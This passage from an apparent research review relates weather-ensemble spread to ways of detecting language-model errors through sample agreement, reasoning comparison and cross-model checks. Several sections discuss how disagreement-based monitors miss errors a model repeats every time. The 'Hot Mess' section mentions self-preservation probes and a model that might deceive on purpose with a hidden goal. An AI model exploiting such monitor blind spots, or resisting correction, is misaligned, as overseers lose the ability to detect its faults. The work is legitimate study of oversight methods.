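If the long-run standard deviation is 5 degrees, an ensemble with a mean equal to the long-run average and a spread of 4 degrees has D = 0.04. An ensemble with a mean 5 degrees above that average and a spread of 5 degrees has D = 0.5, so it is far more informative despite its larger spread. In very large ensembles from a simplified global model, Kleeman found that predictability varied more with the signal than with the spread. He suggests this may help explain why spread is often only loosely related to forecast skill.

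The finding matters most for skill scores that measure how much a forecast improves on predicting normal conditions. It matters less for predicting the size of an error, because error size in a perfect ensemble depends on the spread, regardless of the signal. Kleeman also assumed a perfect model, so the result does not cover errors in the model.

### Why ensembles have too little spread

Real ensembles are often underdispersed, as the Brahmaputra rainfall forecasts generally were, though less so at longer lead times. The main reason is that their members do not vary in everything that can go wrong. If all members use the same model, they share its faults. If their starting states are all small variations on one badly wrong estimate, none may be close to the real atmosphere.

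Spread can follow one source of error and miss another. *Flow dependent ensemble spread in seasonal forecasts of the boreal winter extratropics* examined 110 years of winter forecasts of two large pressure patterns, one over the North Atlantic and one over the Pacific and North America, and found a good relationship between spread and error from year to year. But the size of the errors also changed over the decades while the spread hardly did, which a test on a few recent winters could not have revealed.

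Forecasters can add the missing variation by randomly perturbing the model's physics or combining several models. They can also give different members different formulas for processes such as clouds, which are often smaller than the boxes a model divides the atmosphere into.

The best remedy depends on where the errors come from. Grimit and Mass (2002) argue that over the American Midwest, where thunderstorms are important, errors in the model may grow as much as errors in the starting state, so varying the model's formulas may help as much as varying the starting state. They considered the starting state more important over the Pacific Northwest, because the weather there arrives from an ocean with few observations. They also cite a 2001 study by Richardson of an ensemble that combined several models and starting states. Richardson found that using just one model with the different starting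 states could provide up to 80% of the ensemble's improvement over a single forecast.

Adding models can also create spread that is unrelated to the day's uncertainty. If one model is always 2 degrees warmer than another, the difference adds to the spread every day. In their later work, Grimit and Mass therefore subtracted each member's average error over the previous 14 days before measuring spread.

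Machine-learned ensembles also vary in how well their spread matches their error. GenCast's ratio of spread to error was close to 1, but the river-flow networks in the previous section had far too little spread for their errors.

### Unreliable ensembles that pass the usual tests

Forecasters often check for underdispersion by comparing average spread with average error. Another common check is the rank histogram. For each forecast, they sort the members from lowest to highest and record where the observed value ranks among them. If the observed value is exchangeable with the members, it falls in each position equally often and the histogram is flat. If the ensemble is underdispersed, the observed value falls below or above all the members too often, and the histogram is U-shaped.

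The previous section gave an invented example in which spread matched error although the ensemble was unreliable. Dirkson and Buehner show that the rank histogram can fail in the same way, and they found a real case in Canada's global ensemble. They examined 20-member, five-day summer forecasts of temperature several hundred meters above sea level. Over much of the southeastern United States, each member's temperature varied too much over the two months of the test. Even so, spread matched error once they removed the average bias, and the rank histogram was approximately flat.

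Forecasters found the faults when they looked at particular kinds of days. When the ensemble mean was far from normal, the real temperature was often close to the members nearest normal. The ensemble also overestimated the probability of unusually warm conditions. In tests over the whole period, these errors and opposite errors on other days canceled out.

The tests can also suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose the true temperature has a variance of 1 over many days and each member has a variance of 4, with equal means. Suppose too that the correlation is 0.9 both between two members and between a member and the truth. In a very large ensemble,

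average ensemble variance = 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4,

average squared error = 1 + 3.6 − (2 × 1.8) = 1.

The ensemble looks underdispersed. A forecaster could add random noise with a variance of 0.6 to each member, which would raise the ensemble variance to 1 to match the error but would not reduce the error. The real fault is that the members depart too far from normal conditions. Halving each member's departure would correct this and reduce both the ensemble variance and the squared error to 0.1, even though the test indicated that the spread was already too small.

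Dirkson and Buehner therefore recommend checking separately whether ensemble members have the same mean over time as the truth, whether they have the same variance over time, and whether two members correlate with each other as strongly as a member correlates with the truth.

### The effect of a small ensemble

An ensemble can also fail a test because it is small. The simulation by Kolczynski and colleagues showed that sampling noise in the measured spread flattens the slope of squared error against ensemble variance, even if the ensemble is perfect.

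Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derive the slope to expect from a perfect ensemble:

expected slope = 1 − N/V.

V is the variance of the measured ensemble variance across cases, and N is the part of V that comes from drawing a limited number of members. Both can be estimated from the ensemble, without observations. For normally distributed forecasts with b = 0.3, the expected slope is about 0.88 with 50 members, 0.58 with ten and 0.38 with five.

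Spaeth and Roberts applied this to European forecasts of weekly temperature four weeks ahead, with ten members and start dates from 2005 to 2024. The slopes differed significantly from those of a perfect ensemble over only about 15% of the globe. Someone who expected a slope of 1 would have blamed the model for a weakness that came mostly from the number of members.

The same effect distorts probabilities that forecasters obtain by counting members. Spaeth and Roberts counted how many members predicted a temperature in the middle third of the usual range. With ten members, 90% of the predicted probabilities lay between 10% and 60%, but the event occurred only about 27% to 34% of the time. Most of the apparent differences between forecasts were sampling noise. With 100 members, the range of predicted probabilities narrowed to 19% to 41%, and the range of corresponding frequencies widened to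 23% to 36%. The larger ensemble was available for only 20 starting dates, so its figures are less certain.

Agreement among ten samples from a language model is also a count of this kind. Ten samples can still separate many of the inputs if the true shares are spread out between 0 and 1, but if the shares differ little from one input to the next, most of the differences in measured agreement will be noise.

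### Conditions to check on another system

The weather studies suggest several conditions for spread to be informative, which researchers can test on any system that produces repeated outputs. For a language model, inputs replace days, and labels that identify wrong or harmful outputs replace the observed weather.

Spread has to vary between cases by more than sampling noise. Researchers can check this before they have any labels by splitting each case's samples in half and measuring the spread in each half. If the two measurements barely correlate across cases, the ensemble is too small or the real spread is nearly constant.

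When researchers group cases by spread, the error rate should be low in the group with the least spread and rise as spread increases. Eric Grimit's thesis, *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles*, sets a stricter standard for weather, requiring the ensemble variance to equal the error variance within every class of spread. Researchers should repeat the comparison for different kinds of cases and over different periods, because the Canadian errors canceled out in the overall averages and the seasonal errors changed only over decades.

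The members also have to differ in whatever causes the errors. A large error in cases where all members agree is evidence that they do not. Forecasters can vary one suspected cause at a time, such as the starting state or the model, and measure how much the spread grows in those cases, which can help them find the missing cause.

Spread should also predict errors better than information that takes less computation to get. For weather, this information was the recent error at the same place or the amount of rain in the forecast. For a language model, it could be the past error rate on the same type of task or the length of a single answer. The comparison should be made on cases that were not used to fit either predictor, because the small gain Jewson found from using spread was not significant on new data.

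## Experiments on predicting wrong answers

Researchers can test disagreement on questions with known answers by checking whether the model is wrong more often when its samples agree less. In most such tests, agreement predicts correctness better than chance. How much better depends on the model, the subject and the number of samples. In one large test, nearly half of a model's high-agreement answers were wrong.

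### Agreement and stated confidence

Del and colleagues tested three open models that write long reasoning chains before answering: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their 17 question sets covered mathematics, other STEM subjects, and a group they call humanities, which includes law, business and psychology. Most questions were multiple choice. They generated ten samples per question, then repeatedly drew two, five or eight at random to estimate how well agreement works with that many samples. They also had each model rate its confidence as a number up to 100, and averaged this over the samples that gave the majority answer.

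| Score | Samples | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, STEM | AUROC, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

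Agreement predicted correctness best in mathematics and worst in humanities. Stated confidence did slightly better than agreement on average, even though a single statement of confidence needs only one run. In law, however, with eight samples, agreement reached 0.668 and stated confidence only 0.594.

The largest gain came from averaging the two scores, agreement and stated confidence. With two samples, the combination outperformed what either score alone achieved with eight, and changing the weights made little difference. Two samples either agree or differ, so agreement can only sort questions into two groups. Stated confidence can then rank the questions within each group. Del and colleagues also found that the two scores were least correlated with few samples, which is when combining them helped most.

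The averages include some weak results. When Qwen3 answered grade-school math problems, agreement had an AUROC of 0.570 with two samples and only 0.597 with eight. For two samples, the AUROC equals one half plus half the difference between the agreement rates for right and wrong answers, so 0.570 means that the samples agreed only 14 percentage points more often when the answer was right.

For the same total number of tokens, agreement was also a much weaker predictor when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. This is partly because fewer long chains fit within that total. Del and colleagues also suggest that a model may consider and discard alternatives within one long chain, so some of its uncertainty no longer appears as a difference between samples.

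### High agreement on wrong answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 samples from an assignment in a graduate computer science course. The 53 people who did the assignment ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions 50 times per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

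Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. It was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. These numbers look worse than the AUROCs above partly because they use a different scale. If a share q of the majority answers is right and no two questions have the same agreement, a rank correlation r corresponds to

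AUROC = ½ + r / (2√(3q(1 − q))).

The correlation of 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the correlation of 0.59 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME corresponds to about 0.87. Ties in agreement make the true AUROCs somewhat lower.

GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement on GPQA, 0.89, but was no more accurate than the mini version. The table shows how often the majority answer was wrong at different levels of agreement. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the overall error rate.

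| Model on GPQA | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | About 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | About 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | About 65% |

Low agreement was a useful warning for all three, since most of those answers were wrong. They differed in how often their high-agreement answers were wrong. Of the GPT-4.1 answers with at least 80% agreement, 48% were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Ding notes that this fits earlier evidence that later training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, but does not test the cause.

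Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding reran 48 of the GPQA questions with the options in two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and the mini version's on 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, instead of the expected 25%. Fifty samples with one fixed order share this bias, so their agreement does not reveal it.

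The study has several limits. The students wrote their own prompts, and only one of the six set-ups told the model to reason step by step, so most of the results concern repeated answers more than repeated reasoning. The students did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated part of the comparison with versions dated April 2025 and again found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers matched each other more often than mini's did at equal accuracy, but the difference in correlation was not significant. The models are old by current standards and were not trained to reason at length. A few GPQA questions also seem to have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, which would inflate the error rate at high agreement.

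Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check on newer models from Anthropic, drawing ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, and agreement correlated with correctness at 0.74, compared with 0.44 for Opus. But Sonnet's majority answers were right on only about two more questions than Opus's, and the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap. Ding also could not control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning. The check shows that models other than GPT-4.1 also make confident errors, but it is too small to show that agreement predicts correctness less well in larger models.

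Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Ding simulated stopping sampling once a consensus had formed, which gave the same accuracy with an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50. Using low agreement to decide when to use a larger model worked less well. The best such rule got 36% of the questions right, compared with 40% for using GPT-4.1 mini every time, because the larger model was no better at the hard questions.

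### When voting makes answers worse

A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single run. For example, if a model gives the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 50% of the time, a vote among 64 runs is right only about 3% of the time.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, using 64 samples per question from two small models not specially trained in reasoning. Compared with a single run, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting gained more on the questions it helped than it lost on the others. For example, if the right option has a 40% probability and the three wrong ones have 20% each, voting raises the chance of a right answer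 from 40% to about 95%.

Bahuguna then tested an agreement check that uses less compute. It drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six matched. Otherwise, it took a vote among 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as when always voting among 64. None of the 22 settings of the check did meaningfully better. The check reduced the average number of samples to 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but did not prevent the harm.

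The first version of the paper attributed this to confidence not tracking correctness. Bahuguna has since withdrawn that as a general explanation and calls the failure of the agreement check an open problem. The check's design explains at least part of the failure. If six of eight samples give the same answer, a vote among 64 will usually give that answer too, so the check rarely changes the result, whether that answer is right or wrong.

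The accuracy at each level of agreement is therefore better evidence about agreement itself. On questions where at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% on the other questions. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and about 32%, so high agreement did not signal a correct answer. Llama's accuracy in single runs was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so there were few reliable answers to identify. Both models are small, and Bahuguna could not complete a comparison with models trained to reason.

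Token probabilities did not solve the problem either. Bahuguna tried averaging next-token entropy over the whole chain, but the answer was only one of about 600 tokens, so the average mostly reflected the prose. At the answer token itself, the model was almost certain of whichever letter it wrote. In samples that disagreed with the majority, it typically favored that letter over the next option by odds of at least 780 million to one. This suggests that the chain of reasoning determines the answer before the model writes it, and that the uncertainty lies in which chain the model produces.

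### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

If so, comparing the chains might reveal errors that comparing the answers misses. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, tested this on about 38,000 cases from eight sets of questions, with five samples per case. They used a separate model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For two responses R and S, their score is

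score(R, S) = the minimum over sentences s in S of the maximum over sentences r in R of [P(r implies s) − P(r contradicts s)].

For each sentence in S, the maximum is the support it gets from the sentence in R that supports it best. The minimum is the lowest of these values, so a single conflict can lower the score of the whole pair. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores over all pairs, then combined this average with answer agreement, giving each equal weight.

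In one example, GPT-4 was asked for the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four of its five samples answered "American" and one gave the correct answer, "Canadian". Answer agreement was 0.8, high enough to pass, but the chains contained conflicting information about the actor, so the combined score flagged the answer as wrong.

Across all 45 combinations of model and question set, adding the reasoning raised the F1 score for detecting wrong answers by an average of 5.1 percentage points. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged, and it depends on the threshold for flagging. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, rose by only 2.97 points. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, since answer agreement among five samples has few possible values. The reasoning score also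 did not replace answer agreement. For GPT-4 on one question set, F1 was 60.6% with the reasoning alone, 64.0% with the answers alone and 70.3% with both. Most of the models date from the GPT-3.5 period and wrote much shorter chains than current reasoning models do.

Reasoning chains can avoid contradicting each other without agreeing. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) studied systems in which several language-model agents debate a medical question and consensus is taken as a sign that the answer is reliable. They developed automated measures of whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasoning. On two sets of medical questions, they found that debate reduced the number of detected contradictions, while the agents' reasoning became less similar in meaning. Texts that discuss different things are unlikely to contradict each other, so a monitor that counts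 only contradictions could wrongly register this as agreement. However, different reasoning does not necessarily indicate a problem, since a correct diagnosis can have several independent justifications. The result also may not apply to separately sampled chains, because debating agents read one another's arguments.

Similar reasoning can also lead to opposite conclusions. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) describes a content-moderation system in which five agents each decide whether to keep or remove an item and write down their reasons. The system sorts items by whether the reasons are similar and whether the decisions agree. By default, it sends an item to a person when the reasons are similar but the decisions differ, which suggests that the agents see the same considerations but weigh them differently. The paper used 600 items to test whether these categories match disagreement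 among human moderators, rather than whether they predict wrong answers. Wawer (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, reports that a rule based on both reasons and decisions outperformed rules based on decisions alone.

Another approach tests how stable a chain is instead of comparing its text with other chains. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each chain after 75% of its tokens, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. They tested five reasoning models on four sets of hard math and science questions. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and question set. When GPT-OSS-120B answered olympiad-level science questions, right answers recurred 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. In the weakest result, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%.

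They used these recurrences to weight the votes, which can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. Suppose there are only two possible answers. Let π be the share of runs that give the right one, and let r_C and r_W be the chances that a right and a wrong answer recur. If the two endings of a chain give different answers, they add equal weight to both sides and cancel out. With many chains, the right answer therefore wins if

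π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W, which means π > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

With recurrence rates of 66.0% and 22.3%, the right answer needs only about 25% of the runs instead of more than half. The 25% figure is only a guide, because real questions have more than two possible answers. In the experiments, weighted voting usually matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

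Recurrence had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80 and was the best of the scores tested in 15 of the 20 combinations. But this AUROC compares right and wrong samples for the same question, whereas Del and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to different questions. A score can identify hard questions without showing which sample to trust, and this seems to be true of stated confidence. It did well across questions in Del and colleagues' tests, but its AUROC within questions was only 0.44 to 0.61 in Iwase and colleagues' tests.

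A monitor that decides whether to accept an answer needs to work across questions. The within-question AUROC leaves out every question on which all the samples were wrong, since there is no right sample to compare them with. It therefore does not show whether recurrence would detect an error the model makes every time. The method also requires the full chain and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it.

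### How much of the error varies between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error changes from one run to the next. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems that fail will consistently pursue a wrong goal or act like a "hot mess", with no stable goal at all. They divided the error into squared bias and variance, and defined a measure they call error-incoherence:

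error-incoherence = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors in every run. A value near 1 means its average output is close to the target, but individual runs vary around it.

For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Let f be the probabilities that one run gives to the options, and f̄ the average of f over all runs. One version of the split is

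average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences over the options. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If A is right and half the runs choose A and half choose B, the error is 1, of which 0.5 is bias and 0.5 is variance. If every run chooses B, the error is 2 and all of it is bias. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a similar split based on logarithms of the probabilities, and both versions showed the same trends.

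The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models of several sizes, with at least 30 samples per question. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. They ran each of these questions three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt. They also had the commercial models give a probability for every option. If one run gives the right option 60% and another gives it 90%, the difference counts as variance even though both runs favor the same answer.

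The coding tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent tried to fix each problem 30 times by working in a command line, and the researchers recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) each solution passed. A test that passes in half the runs has an error of 0.5, split equally between squared bias and variance. Because the measure compares only test results, two runs can edit entirely different files and still count as identical if their code passes the same tests.

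The safety tasks asked models about matters such as self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their goals. In the multiple-choice version, each question had a labeled safe answer. In the open-ended version, the researchers removed the options and used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far the 30 answers lay from their average. This measures variance but not bias, which requires a target answer. The answers are statements about what a model would do, which may differ from what it does as an agent.

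In all these settings, variance generally made up a larger share of the error on questions where models wrote longer chains or took more actions. On the open-ended safety questions, the answers themselves varied more. When Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected, it switched between two options in almost every sample. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest. They also left out multiple-choice safety sets without noticeable trends, so the published plots may make the pattern look more uniform than it was.

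Longer chains often go with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. They divided the runs on each GPQA question at the median chain length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share but similar accuracy. Splitting the coding runs by number of actions gave the same result. By contrast, setting a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several runs lowered the share much more. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of runs averaged, while the bias stayed the same.

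The effect of model size was less clear. The variance share was lower in larger Qwen3 models on easy MMLU questions and the same or higher on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, the bias of the final position fell faster than its variance. In an older survey included in the paper, people judged the more intelligent animals, AI models and organizations to be less coherent.

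### Criticism and replies

RobertM, a user of the online forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent although it almost never fails, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that most of the experiments did not show larger models becoming less coherent, and that the paper assumes that models do not deceive on purpose.

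One of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. Hägele and colleagues later revised their blog post. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, apologized for parts of the blog post but defended the paper, saying that the link with model size is complex while the link with task length is very robust. He also said that a deceptive model fits the framework because it would repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome, which counts as a large bias. That is a fair point about definitions, but none of the experiments included a model with a hidden goal.

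*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short chains on the same question. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two options, while longer arguments can support more. Longer chains would then lead to more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. The experiments do not rule this out. For a monitor that uses chain length as a low-compute predictor, the cause matters less than whether length predicts errors.

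### Why a large variance share does not flag each error

Disagreement can miss every wrong majority answer even if most of the total error is variance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 98 of them, each run is wrong with probability 0.1. On the other two, every run gives the same wrong answer. If a wrong run scores 1 and a right run scores 0, the total error is 98 × 0.1 + 2 = 11.8. The total variance is 98 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.82, or 75% of the error.

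A monitor that draws ten samples per question will find some disagreement on about 64 of the 98 questions. If the system returns the majority answer, nearly all of these alarms are false, because the majority answer is almost always right on these questions. If the system returns a single run instead, the alarms are more useful because they identify questions where that run could have gone wrong, though they don't show whether it did. In both cases, the monitor misses the two questions where the majority answer is wrong, because all ten samples give the same answer.

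The variance share is a total over many questions, so it does not show how the errors are distributed among them. Hägele and colleagues found that about 30 samples were enough for stable estimates over a whole set of questions, but not necessarily for a single question. More samples can turn up rare answers that the first 30 missed. A monitor must judge one question at a time, usually with far fewer samples.

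## Errors that repeat across samples and across models

Comparing a model's samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes in every run. Such errors can be common. In Ding's study, nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to the science questions were wrong. One remedy is to compare the model's answers with those of a different model. How well this works depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

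### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model repeats it in every sample. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and, when it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

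They then measured how well several scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of results across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
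| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Trained probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows largely from the definition. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, none can have a higher alarm score than a right answer. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, so it cannot exceed 0.5. (A few measured values are slightly higher, so some of the entropies were not exactly zero.)

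The other scores also got worse, which is more informative because none of them compares samples. The best of them was the probe, a small classifier that is trained on labeled answers and uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Even the probe was worse at telling self-consistent errors from right answers than at telling inconsistent errors from right answers.

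Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Suppose a small model makes 20 inconsistent and 5 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 5 of each. The larger model makes fewer errors, but repeated sampling cannot reveal 50% of them, compared with 20% for the small model.

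The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer with probability 0.95 at temperature 1 and one other answer with probability 0.05. At temperature 1, all 15 samples repeat the error about 46% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.997, and all 15 samples repeat it about 96% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as self-consistent might therefore have shown some disagreement at a higher temperature.

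Tan and colleagues did not test what causes these errors, but suggested that misconceptions in the training data may be one source. The benchmark TruthfulQA allows a more direct test, because its 817 questions invite wrong answers that many people believe. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on this benchmark across the four models they compared, including 0.58 for Qwen2-7B. Farquhar and colleagues had reported an average of 0.790 on more ordinary questions.

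Probes reached 0.80 to 0.94 on the same questions, so the models' activations contained information about correctness that their samples did not show. But Cho and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers instead of having the models write them. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other question sets, although training on several sets helped most models. The four models were small, and two were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

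### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case of checking one model with another, in which both judge whether the same claim is true. They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

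false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second multiplies the correlation by the standard deviations of the two models' errors.

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, r = 0 and false agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Comparing the models then exposes 90% of the more accurate model's errors. If the less accurate model also makes every error that the more accurate one makes, false agreement is 5% and the comparison exposes none of the more accurate model's errors. The correlation is then 0.045/(0.30 × 0.218) = 0.69, where 0.30 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the two models' errors. It cannot reach 1 because the models have different error rates.

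Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. They compared families using probes, which read each model's verdict from its activations instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but false agreement was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 within families to 0.35 across them, while false agreement rose slightly from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%.

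The formula shows why the lower correlation helped so little. With the first type of probe, error rates averaged about 21%, so chance alone would produce shared errors on about 5% of false claims, whichever families were paired. Among the families with more than one model, the correlation term fell only from 4.9% to 3.8%.

Correlation between models' errors matters more when the models are accurate. If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by about a sixth, from 9.8% to 8.2%. If each has an error rate of 1%, the same change reduces it by more than a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%, and independent errors would bring it down to 0.01%. The benefit was small in the experiment but may be proportionally larger for models that rarely err. The researchers also turned off reasoning in the models that had it, so the result may not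 hold for answers that follow long reasoning chains.

### Finding shared errors without labels

The formula needs labels to determine the error rates. Gorbett and colleagues also derive a lower bound, which they call the consistency floor, that needs no labels. It uses pairs of contradictory claims, exactly one of which is true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept them share an error, whichever claim is false. The bound is the share of pairs on which this happens.

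Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's verdicts are consistent with each other, so without labels they look the same as correct verdicts.

The size of the gap depends on how the models err. The floor computed from their raw yes-or-no outputs was 71% to 98% of the actual false agreement, depending on the set of claims. It was this high partly because the models answered yes too often, which leads them to accept both claims in a pair. After a correction for this tendency, the floor fell to between 30% and 78%. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, it was as low as 5%.

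A floor near zero is therefore weak evidence that two models share few errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabeled verdicts cannot guarantee a higher floor without further assumptions. If a model consistently defended one false position, there would be no contradiction to find. The method also depends on well-formed pairs, because accepting both claims is correct if both are true.

### The number of independent votes

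Adding more models raises the question of how much each one contributes. Suppose n models have errors with the same variance σ² and the same correlation r between every two models. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

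If n models make errors with a correlation of r, the effective number of independent models is n when r = 0. When r is positive, this number approaches 1/r as n grows, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models are equivalent to at most two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

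All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would be wrong if the models' errors were independent. Disagreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where the models disagreed. But the vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%).

Using models from different developers did little to make the errors independent. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Some items have no clear answer, which may have made the models' errors seem more alike than they were, but the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179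 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

More accurate models can share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in large public collections of model results, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found it when models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

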